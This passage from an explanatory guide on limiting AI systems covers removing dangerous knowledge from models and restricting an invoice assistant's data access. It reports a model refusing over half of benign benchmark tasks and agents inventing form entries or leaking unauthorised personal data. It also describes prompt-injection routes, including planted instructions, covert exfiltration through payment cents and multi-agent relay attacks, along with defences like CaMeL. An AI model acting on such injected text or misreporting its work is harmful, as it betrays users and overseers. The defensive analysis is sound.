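The invoice assistant's specification sets no requirements for the model inside it, but limits on the surrounding system are not always enough. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may want it to contain no useful information about biological weapons. Users can discard the software around the model, so the developer has to keep that information out of the model itself.

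A developer can remove a capability at several stages. It can train a small or narrow model, filter the training text, confine a kind of knowledge to parts of the network that it later deletes, or make a finished model unlearn the capability. It can also train the model to refuse, but this doesn't remove the capability. Acting later is usually cheaper but leaves more of the capability in the network.

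Much of the research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The developer can't recall the copies. Researchers therefore judge how well a capability was removed by how much further training it takes to restore it. This measure is also useful for models that stay on the developer's servers, because a capability that returns after very little training was probably still in the network.

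### Starting with a small or narrow model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions slightly. What the model learns depends on how many parameters it has and what the text contains, and a developer can limit either.

Limiting a model's size reduces its useful and harmful abilities alike. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. The correlation between predictions and laboratory results was higher for the largest ordinary model than for the smallest, by 0.196 for viral proteins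 and 0.232 for other proteins. Choosing the smallest model to limit its abilities with viral proteins would therefore weaken its predictions for other proteins slightly more.

Limiting the training text is more selective, but it is hard to do thoroughly. A model for invoices must first learn to read, and the general text that teaches it to read covers almost every subject. Even small traces of a subject can be enough for a model to learn some of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

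A narrow model can also be dangerous within its own field. Biological models are small and usually published, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that they could help someone design a hazardous pathogen. For this reason, Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

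### Filtering the training text

To filter training data, a developer first defines the unwanted knowledge. Software then scores every document for that knowledge and removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents.

The best-known public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that relates to weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. A plain text search for these terms cleared about 92% of the training documents, and a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then judged the rest. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model. Training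 from scratch takes far more, and a developer can't repeat it every time it thinks of another subject to remove.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document the search had flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The filtered models scored about at chance on questions about weapons-related biology when they had to judge each answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but not as badly as models treated after training. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

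The filtered models also showed little of the missing knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the methods applied after training could withstand.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reverse this protection costs less than $100 for someone who has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect getting the text to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it. The protection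 is therefore much stronger when the removed documents are hard to obtain.

The protein experiments had a similar result. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, and the largest model's correlation on viral mutations fell by 0.124 while its results on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. The most expensive ability to restore was the largest model's prediction of viral protein sequences, which took only $47 to $79 of computing time. Restoring its mutation predictions cost about a third as much. Recovery cost at least three times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, but the amount was still small.

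### How broad the filter should be

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The filtered model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points above chance, or about a third. Scores for general knowledge, programming and prose did not drop significantly.

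Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost third would return after further training. The experiment also showed how hard it is to test a filter before using it. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the test documents, which a language model had written. But when the researchers added it as a second stage of the real filter, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents differ too much from real training documents.

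This result may differ from O'Brien and colleagues' partly because the filters differed in breadth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The two experiments used different models and tests, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. A broader filter also removes more legitimate science, so a developer who wants a useful biology model can't filter out very much biology.

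Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents removes less of the training data. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without harming the model's knowledge of biology. Their software labelled medical tokens, then either prevented the model from learning to predict them or replaced them with a blank. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest, with medical tokens blanked out, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The model with filtered tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

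In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they adjusted the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on filtered text before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. Twenty times the $100 estimate would still be only $2,000 of computing, though the estimate and the 20-fold increase come from different models. The extra text could be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost if suitable text is scarce.

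Several of these studies found that filtering works better as models grow, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens. But a larger filtered model can still be more capable in the filtered domain than a smaller one. In the protein experiments, the same increase in size improved filtered models' performance on viral mutations 36% as much as it improved unfiltered models' performance. A developer who cares about the absolute level of danger can't rely on the widening gap alone.

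Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, then trained to behave safely, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas being rude or willing to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. Removing documents would then keep a model from learning the fact much more reliably than it would prevent the behaviour.

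*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same techniques can also be misused politically, to remove a historical event or a viewpoint. Keyword filters are enough to remove many specific facts, and someone who alters public data can influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. An outside auditor should therefore be able to read a filter's definition of unwanted knowledge.

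### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering fails where the labels are wrong, and a developer who wants a second version of the model for vetted virologists has to train again. Knowledge localisation is meant to solve both problems by training the model to store the sensitive material in a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic method. During training, software calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to improve the prediction. Normally the software makes all of these changes, but in gradient routing it blocks some of them, depending on what the training text is about.

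Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of each layer for biology and treated three kinds of text differently:

- For articles labelled as biology, the whole network made the prediction, but the software changed only the reserved parameters.
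- For a sample of articles labelled as something else, the software switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- The remaining articles, which could contain unnoticed biology, trained the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

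The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once labelled text has trained the reserved part to handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and then deleted its Spanish. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount missed. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish before training instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

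Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of modules, while filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations the researchers compared.

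Deleting a subject can leave a model with some ability to predict text about it. Roland and colleagues score this ability by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict the text equally well. In an early test with children's stories, a model scored 0.61 on one deleted topic, meaning it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. Filtering scored 0.65. The researchers think that in small models most of this remaining ability comes from general knowledge of language, and the scores for deleted subjects did fall as models grew to 5 billion parameters. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, and filtering scored 0.85.

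Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that GRAM freezes the general part of the network while a module learns. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, however, the software was set to let sensitive text change the general part about half the time. Allowing these changes improves the model's command of the subject when the module is on, but it also puts more of the subject outside the module. An auditor would want to know how often the software allows them.

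Deleting the virology module after training, before publishing the model, removes whatever that module held. If the developer instead keeps the module on a server and switches it on for approved customers, the model still has the capability, and a permission in the server's software stops other customers from using it. That may be adequate, but auditors need to test it as they would any other permission.

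Roland and colleagues haven't tested GRAM at the scale of the most capable models, and they don't know how it interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it hasn't used the method in any production model and is "not sure it ever will".

### Unlearning after training

A developer can try to remove knowledge from a finished model without training a new one. The developer collects examples of the unwanted knowledge and of knowledge to keep, then adjusts the model until it does badly on the first set and still does well on the second. One method, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Another, circuit breaking, changes the network's internal activity on unwanted text so that it no longer resembles the original, while leaving activity on other text unchanged.

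Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, and the result can look excellent. On some of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking suppressed weapons-related biology better than filtering did. But the knowledge tends to return quickly. Shilov and colleagues compared how much biology text it took to bring their models back to the level of one that had never lost its biology:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
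|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU, a widely used method | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a part and deleting it | 92 million tokens |

Roland and colleagues also found that further training on about half a million tokens mostly reversed MaxEnt. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that adjusting a finished model usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

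Unlearned knowledge can return by accident. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, further training on text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, while filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Companies often train a purchased model further on their own documents. If the invented company did this with old invoices, it could undo a vendor's unlearning without anyone noticing. Clause 10 of its specification, which ends the approval when the model changes, should therefore cover further training as well as replacement.

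O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. It gave no clear benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess the right answers.

### Refusal removes nothing

In refusal training, which comes last, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines most such requests. This changes which answers the model gives. According to Anthropic's account of GRAM, refusals and the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs leave the knowledge stored in the model unchanged.

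Training a model to refuse takes few resources and doesn't damage its knowledge of useful science, and the developer can adjust the refusals after release. Refusals also stop people who make no effort to get round them. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering experiments, argues that suppressing knowledge in this way can only plausibly work where people reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the refusals away.

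A model that refuses dangerous requests and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer them both get a perfect score on a test that only counts harmful answers. Further training can reveal the difference, because the first model only has to stop refusing, while the second has to learn the subject. If a specification requires a model to be unable to do something, the test should therefore not be a refusal rate.

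A developer can filter a model's training data and also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did. This runs against some researchers' worry that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to recognise when it should refuse.

### Why removal is incomplete

The hardest problem is that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. A programming assistant has to understand security flaws to avoid them, and both vaccine makers and weapons makers use knowledge of virology. Roland and colleagues accept that where the overlap is large, it may be impossible for any method to separate the two cleanly. The experiments mostly avoided this problem by using subjects that are fairly easy to separate, such as Spanish from English or Lisp from other programming languages.

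Labeling documents accurately is a more practical difficulty. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the harmful documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. If one in a thousand documents in a collection of 400 million were harmful, missing 2% of the harmful ones would let 8,000 through. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains the model on enough of what remains, but this also removes harmless material.

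A capable model might also rediscover the knowledge its developer removed, since people first worked it out from more basic facts. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a reader's question on the forum LessWrong about the GRAM research, raises this possibility. Most of the experiments described here measured how well small models predict text or answer short questions, and none tested whether a model could reconstruct a missing field through long reasoning. The results probably overstate how well the same removal would hold in today's leading models, which are much better at such reasoning.

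A model that never saw a piece of information in training can still read it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions about biological threats together with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien writes that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve.

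O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful to a developer who keeps control of the model. The developer could filter the training text and then give trusted users a database of the missing material. It would then control who can reach the dangerous knowledge through access to documents, which is much easier to inspect than a network's parameters.

### What developers report, and what they can claim

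Developers of commercial models filter their training data but have published few details. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) reviewed public statements from several leading developers and found that none gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much, or how it had judged the result.

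*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of harmful content, including sexual material and sensitive personal information, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. A buyer can conclude from this description that the developer removed some text, but not that the model lacks any particular ability.

To support a claim that it has removed a capability, a developer would have to name the subject, describe the filter or the deleted part of the model, and report how the model performed before and after a stated amount of further training. It would also need evidence that it trained the model on the data it describes. It could then reasonably claim that misusing that kind of knowledge takes more effort, and say roughly how much more. For example, it could state that the model still scored near chance on a particular virology test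 after further training on 300 million tokens.

The test does not justify claiming that the model is unable to help with biological weapons. It covers only some of the relevant knowledge, a more determined effort might restore more of that knowledge, and a document given to the model might supply the rest. The results also apply only to the version the researchers tested, since further training can change what the model knows.

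For the invented company, removing a capability would be useful mainly as a backup in case the other limits failed. A model without programming skills would then be less able to break out of its software. But the company's 2,000 suppliers send it documents every working day, and the model reads all of them. Outsiders can therefore give the model new text whatever its developer removed, so the company still has to control what the assistant reads and what it can do afterwards.

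## Limiting the data the system can reach

The invented company had little control over what its model learned during training, but it decides what data the invoice assistant reads when it runs. Least privilege applies to this data too, so the assistant should get only the records its task needs. This rule is hard to apply because data reaches a running system by several routes, and closing one leaves the others open. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of a run, not only in the final answer. Each benchmark in the survey tested only one route.

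### Five routes for data

The prompt is all the text the model receives, including its standing instructions, the user's request and any document it has to work on. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. Some let the model fetch more data from connected accounts, such as a mailbox or a database. Some keep notes between sessions, and nearly all log what happens in each run.

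Each route needs its own limit. The last column applies these limits to the invented assistant.

| Route | Limit | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Include only material for the current task | One invoice and the standing instructions |
| Search over documents | Check permissions before searching | Purchase orders from the supplier on the invoice |
| Connected accounts | Give the system its own login, restricted to named records and fields | One supplier record, without the bank details |
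| Memory between sessions | Keep nothing, or keep a separate store for each case and set a deletion date | Nothing |
| Logs | Record identifiers and decisions instead of full text, and restrict who can read them | Invoice number, order number, amount and outcome, which the assistant can write but not read |

Before searching documents, the software should filter out those the user may not see. If it searches everything and then tells the model to ignore the forbidden text, the model has already read that text, which stays out of the answer only if the model follows the instruction. Filtering works only if every document is marked correctly. Very sensitive material, such as payroll files, therefore belongs in a separate store that the system's login cannot open, so that a wrong mark does not expose it.

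The auditor needs activity logs to check that the assistant only handles invoices, but a log with the full text of 50,000 invoices a year is a second copy of the data, often less well protected than the original. If the log records invoice identifiers instead of the full text, the auditor can still look up the few invoices in a sample, and the company doesn't have to store every invoice twice.

### What the GDPR requires

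EU law requires some of these limits for personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The assistant will handle personal data because sole traders send bills under their own names and larger suppliers name a contact person.

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, includes purpose limitation and data minimisation. Purpose limitation means that a company collects personal data for a stated purpose and does not later use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means that the company uses only the data the purpose requires. The company must also be able to show that it complies, so it needs a written reason for each item on the assistant's data list.

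According to the legal commentary *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a breach of data minimisation makes the processing unlawful and can lead to fines. The commentary adds that the principle depends entirely on the purpose, unlike an older German rule that aimed to avoid using data at all. A company that gave its purpose as "improving financial operations" could therefore argue that its AI system needs almost all the finance department's data, though a purpose that vague would probably breach purpose limitation. The narrow purpose in clause 1 of the assistant's specification makes the data list easier to check.

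Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, applies these principles to the choice of a system as well as its operation. The company has to take technical and organisational measures that suit the risks, the cost and the state of the art, but it does not have to impose every possible restriction. By default, the system may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. In the text that the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, this duty covers the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. Keeping a log indefinitely could therefore breach the duty, even if the assistant needed all the data in it at the time.

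### Whether a flow of information suits its setting

A system may need a piece of data and still send it to the wrong place. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed. For example, a supplier properly gives its account number to a customer who owes it money. If the customer's software passes that number to a competing supplier, the flow is improper, even though the software needed the number to make a payment.

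The theory helps with drafting because it requires the company to name a recipient for every kind of data. It is hard to implement in software because many norms are unwritten and people disagree about them. This is easier for a narrow system, since the company can list the few recipients of invoice data but could hardly list every appropriate flow of information through an employee's mailbox.

### One supplier record or 2,000

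Clause 8 of the invented specification lets the assistant read the supplier register but does not limit how much it can read at a time. The simplest arrangement is one permanent credential (a password or digital key) for the whole register, but then a single run that goes wrong could expose all 2,000 records. The company could instead issue a separate credential for each invoice, which opens only that supplier's record. The same run would then expose one record. Each credential would also expire when the assistant finishes with the invoice, so anyone who steals it would have only minutes to use it.

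This means issuing 50,000 credentials a year instead of one. Software can do that easily, but it has to identify the invoice's supplier before the assistant can look anything up. Often it can do so from the sending address or a supplier number. If it fails for 5% of invoices, a clerk would have to handle 10 a day. At two minutes each, that would take 20 minutes a day, or about 83 hours a year.

The company could avoid much of this work by having the model first read the invoice, without any credential, and report the supplier's number. But a forged invoice can carry any supplier's number, so its sender could choose which record to expose. Each invoice would still expose only one record, so a sender who wanted 100 records would need to send 100 invoices, which somebody might notice.

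Limiting an assistant to one record at a time also prevents it from noticing when two suppliers share a bank account, which can be a sign of fraud. An ordinary program with no AI model can compare all the accounts overnight and report only the matches. Similarly, the database can check whether the account number on an invoice matches the register and return yes or no, without revealing the registered number to the assistant.

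*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes least privilege at several levels: which tools the system can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which record or recipient the call names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. A credential for one supplier limits which record the system can reach, and removing the bank details limits what data comes back. The paper argues that tests of such limits should also measure wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users. Testers of the assistant should request a second supplier's record during a run and try an expired credential. The database must refuse both requests and should rarely refuse a legitimate one.

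### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Narrow access reduces what a leak can expose, but the assistant still reads documents from 2,000 outside companies. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An invoice might contain an instruction to the model, and the model might follow it. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection.

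In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that a system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The attacker needs private data to steal and untrusted content to carry the instruction. If the system has no outward channel, it may still follow the instruction, but the data stays inside.

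Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could be sent out. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

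A system can sometimes discard untrusted text before it does harm. In an example Willison discusses, a chatbot turns a customer's request for a car quote into a database query and then deletes the request. A demand for a huge discount hidden in the request therefore never reaches the step that writes the offer. The invoice assistant can't do this because it has to read the invoices to check them. It also needs some private data for the check, so its developers should instead block it from sending data out.

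Clause 7 closes the obvious channels, but a careful auditor would find two more. The first is the clerks' queue, which the assistant writes to. Willison points out that a link can carry data out if a user clicks on it, so the queue should display plain text without working links. The second is the payment amount, which the model chooses from 500,000 possible amounts up to €5,000. A hijacked model could hide a short number in the cents of a payment to the hijacker. Requiring the amount to match the purchase order exactly would close this channel, but part-deliveries would then have to go to a clerk.

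Closing every channel out of the system prevents data theft but not other harm. Malicious instructions in an invoice could still cause the model to approve the invoice for payment, and the payment limits have to contain the damage.

### How CaMeL tracks data

Many assistants have to communicate with outsiders, so their designers cannot simply close the channel. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls which data may pass through it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), also by Willison, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him of a meeting:

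1. A planning model reads the request but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
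4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy written in code. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Hostile text in the email reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step to the program. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023. The text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this is enough to steal a document. The labels guard against this and also protect private data. A summary of the payroll keeps the payroll's list of permitted readers, so the policy can refuse to send it to anyone else.

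The general name for this technique is information-flow control. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends it as the most useful single control because it was the only one in the survey that addressed both leaks built from several harmless-looking pieces of data and conclusions drawn across a whole session.

The labels are reliable only if the software tracks them correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a secret is true. When the secret is false, the change never happens, so the value gets no label, even though anyone who sees "no" can tell that the secret is false. Most such systems tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run, but an attacker who can repeat the attack learns more each time.

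Somebody also has to write the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that this is a burden, and that people who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### CaMeL's results and cost

AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and attacks hidden in the data. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the developers of a rival system ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. The rival completed 59 and let some attacks through. Its developers had an interest in the result and had to adapt CaMeL to fit the test, so CaMeL's figure for completed tasks may be too low.

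In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models. They divided each AgentDojo job among several agents, one of which instructed the rest. They set no policies on data, so their results measure only the protection and drawbacks of separating the planner from untrusted text. "Extended CaMeL" in the table is their own version for groups of agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With extended CaMeL |
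|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the extended version reduced it to zero. Claude Fable 5 scored low largely because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack. These results do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of undefended systems. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, however, GPT-5.5 lost only about five percentage points with CaMeL.

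CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's performance by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks got past every leading model. A model's record of resisting old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist new ones. CaMeL still gives an auditor a better reason to trust a system built on a strong model, because the auditor can read the code that keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

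Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to write the whole program before anyone has looked at the data, so it can't add a step when an email turns out to require one. The invoice assistant mostly avoids this problem, because every invoice needs the same few steps. Engineers can write the program once, and the only model it needs is the quarantined one, which reads the invoice and returns a supplier number, an order number, an amount and a judgement on whether the invoice looks forged. A hostile invoice can still corrupt that judgement, so the specification requires a measured detection rate.

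### Extending CaMeL to groups of agents and to screens

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its message to the notification agent. That agent took the message as a trusted instruction from its user and sent private data to an outsider. The extended version prevents this attack by passing instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

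*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as by paying a recipient whose name came from untrusted text. If it finds one, it reports the path to the planner, which can try again. This avoids wasted work on plans that would have failed at the last step, but the map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects safe programs.

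Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because what they should click depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had a planner plan for many possible situations in advance. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, versus about 5 for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps in a plan went unused in any one run. The protected system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Deceptive content on the screen could still switch it from one planned path to another, but could not add a new path.

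### Data needs that nobody foresaw

All these limits assume that the designer knows what data the task will need. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the designer is wrong. They asked agents to fill in web forms for a job application, a product return, a trip and a medical appointment. Each agent received a summary of the relevant facts, but the form asked for one more item, which was available only in records the user had not authorised. The form contained no hidden instructions, but it also had optional fields with text suggesting that extra detail would help.

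When the agents completed a form, they disclosed on average 38.6% of the details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions, that the researchers had counted as off limits. A score combining the amount and sensitivity of the unauthorised data disclosed about the users averaged 36.2%. When the summary contained everything an ordinary form asked for and the form did not encourage extra detail, the agents completed 83.3% of attempts without unauthorised disclosure.

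Telling the agents to stay within the authorised records only partly worked. With strict instructions, disclosure in the medical task fell to zero, but the agents still opened the forbidden records. In the travel task, disclosure of the users' own data fell from 34.9% to 8.8%, but completed bookings also fell, from 50% to 31.7%. The agents could open the records throughout, so these figures show the effect of changing the instructions, not the credentials. Credentials that could not open the records would have prevented the agents from reading them.

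But enforced limits would not have supplied the missing item. In the job application, three models invented an email address in every run instead of looking for the real one. An invoice assistant that can't find an order number might also make one up. The payment software would reject most invented numbers, but one could match a real order by chance, so the assistant needs an explicit way to report that something is missing.

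A clerk could then grant access to one more record for that invoice. The request should name the record and give a reason from a fixed list, because a hostile invoice could influence any free text the model writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises a similar concern about software that works out permissions from a written request, since a manipulated request may call for more access than the task needs.

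Cheong and colleagues propose a further check just before a form is submitted. A separate model compares each optional field with the summary and deletes anything the summary doesn't contain. In their tests, this reduced disclosure about other people from 43.9% to 1.4% without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the check doesn't cover required fields, and one model sometimes put private details in those. It also runs after the agent has read the data, so it is best used in addition to narrow credentials.

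Identical rules can also give very different results in different software. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) ran the same scenarios under one authorisation policy in eight frameworks for building groups of agents. Unauthorised leakage ranged from 0.29% in Google's framework to 43.38% in AutoGen. The experiment shows that an auditor has to test the running system rather than rely on its written policy, though it did not compare broad with narrow access.

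### How access grows

AI agents often run under the login of the person who started them. In the product return that Cheong and colleagues describe, the user withheld the full order history and payment details, but the agent could reach both through the user's account. If the head of accounts started the invoice assistant this way, it could open the payroll. Companies give senior staff broad access partly because they trust them not to use most of it, and that reason doesn't apply to a model that may follow instructions in an invoice. The assistant should have its own login, and a request should succeed only if both the user's permissions and the task's permissions allow it. Testers can check this by starting the assistant as the most senior user and asking for a file that the user may open but the task doesn't allow.

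Access also widens because narrow limits are inconvenient. Developers value agents for their flexibility, which according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* tempts them to grant broad tools and credentials at the start. In the invented company, an engineer tired of failed lookups might give the assistant access to the whole supplier register, intending to remove it after a week. The complaints would stop, nothing would seem wrong, and the access could remain for years. Temporary access should therefore expire automatically, and someone should regularly compare the credentials in use with the specification. A sudden fall in refused requests is also worth investigating.

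None of these measures affects personal data that is already in the model. A model can memorise names, addresses and other details from its training text, and credentials do not restrict access to them. Filtering the training data can reduce the problem, but only the developer can do that. The company could also cause the problem by training the model further on old invoices. Details of all 2,000 suppliers might then be available in every run, whatever the credential allowed, and deleting a supplier from the register would not delete it from the model. If the company wants to train on its invoices, it should first replace the real names and account numbers with invented ones.

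## Limiting the actions the system can take
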